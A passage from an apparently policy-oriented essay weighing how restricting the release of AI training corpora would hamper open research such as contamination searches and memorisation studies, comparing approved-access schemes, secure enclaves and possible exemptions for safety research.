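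Old corpora become outdated because the web keeps changing. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports that FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC all show shifts over time in vocabulary, sentence structure and topics. DCLM-Baseline stops in 2022, so it has almost nothing about the chatbots people have debated since. Researchers would need newer text to study how that debate affects new models. And if the developers of the next Olmo couldn't publish its training data, researchers couldn't use an old corpus to find out which test questions the model had been trained on.

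#### Small samples

Ceron and colleagues needed only proportions, so they sampled a few hundred thousand documents from datasets of up to 4 terabytes. A sample is much worse for finding something rare. If a test question occurs once in a corpus, a 1% sample has a 1% chance of containing it. Spiesberger and colleagues could show that contamination was common, but they couldn't rule it out for the benchmarks where they found none.

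Small samples also support some training experiments. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) argues that the BabyLM corpus, a small collection modelled on what children hear and read, is good enough for studying how bias arises in a model like BERT. BERT is a small, early language model, so the result is weak evidence about behaviour that appears only in larger models. But if the memorisation team had used the 30-billion-token sample considered earlier, it would have had to repeat the surrounding text about 17 times in its largest runs, which would have changed what it was measuring.

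#### Approved users

Nearly all of these studies could continue if approved researchers could download a dataset, but choosing whom to approve is difficult. *Beyond Release* (2025) warns that selecting people by priority areas of expertise may exclude unforeseen contributions. Several members of the contamination team worked at Arb Research, a small research firm, and two students built OpenWebText. A committee used to working with universities and large laboratories might have rejected both groups.

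Researchers could also run such a scheme themselves. Garrido-Merchán draws on Elinor Ostrom's work on shared fisheries and irrigation systems, whose members set the rules, watch each other and punish violations with escalating penalties. A consortium of universities could manage a corpus in a similar way. But expulsion, the harshest penalty, would be weaker than in a fishery because an expelled laboratory would keep its copy and lose only the updates.

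#### Secure enclaves

Secure enclaves work like the trusted research environments proposed for pathogen data. In SafeInsights, an American education project described in *A Case Study Reexamining the Cold-Start Problem in Knowledge Tracing Models* (2026), researchers test their code on synthetic examples, submit it to run on the real data, and never see a pupil's records. *The Accountability Paradox* (2025) reports that the US Census Bureau's research centres support hundreds of projects a year at 37 sites, and warns that enclaves need the data holder's active cooperation.

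This would work for contamination searches and political classification, whose results are mostly percentages. The contamination team's search needed eight H100s for about two days, which an enclave could plausibly supply. It would work less well for discoveries that come from reading the data. Outsiders found the GPQA questions in Soofi S's training data by looking through the files, and they might not have thought to write a program to search for them.

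Training inside an enclave is much harder. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic and the UK institute ran an evaluation in under two hours, but the model was GPT-2 and the questions were already public. Bloomfield and colleagues say that large training runs on pathogen data may need special clusters. The memorisation team would have needed 200,000 chip-hours inside the enclave, and other researchers would have needed the resulting weights. An operator who only wanted to stop the text from spreading could reasonably release a small model's weights, because nobody can reconstruct the corpus from them.

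### Whether safety research could be exempted

People who favour a restriction can accept all of these losses and still think it worthwhile. If it lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a thousand, a few lost years of research on memorisation would be a small loss by comparison. They can also argue that if the restriction slowed AI development, researchers would have more time to do the work in other ways.

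Whether that trade is a good one depends on how much the restriction would lower the risk. Nobody has measured that, and the one-in-a-thousand figure is only an illustration. If developers kept improving their data in secret, open science would suffer most of the harm and the world would be only a little safer.

Supporters of restriction could also reduce the harm to open science by exempting safety research. This is easy when the safety part of a project is a small addition to an older public corpus. The texts that Wei and colleagues inserted come to 79.9 million tokens, counting the copies. The team could publish those texts and refer readers to DCLM-Baseline for the rest, which wouldn't give anyone a better general corpus. Tice and colleagues could probably do the same with their synthetic documents about well-behaved AI.

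An exemption is harder to write when researchers need a new corpus. Anyone checking the next Olmo's training data for leaked exam questions would need the same files as a company planning to train on them. An exemption that let the developers post those files publicly would undo the restriction, while one limited to approved researchers would amount to controlled access, with the same problem of deciding whom to approve.

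The methods overlap too. Tice and colleagues changed the mixture of training text, trained models and compared their scores, and curators use the same method to find text that improves mathematics. An official could try to separate the two kinds of work by what the scores measure, but some results are useful for both. Spiesberger and colleagues warn evaluators about inflated scores in their contamination study, and a developer could learn from the same study how to inflate them.

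*Position: EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms of Major AI Conferences* (2025) argues that a team may lose the Act's research exemption by releasing a model alongside its paper. If a dataset exemption could be lost in the same way, a safety team could run an experiment but others could not check it.

A workable exemption would probably have to list what safety researchers may publish, such as small additions to old corpora and the models trained on them, and restrict new corpora to enclaves or approved access. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, researchers could ask the technical body's research division whether a project was restricted. The division would still have to decide mixed cases one at a time. For example, a team whose alignment experiment also produced a better training mixture would have to ask permission to publish both the experiment and the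 mixture.
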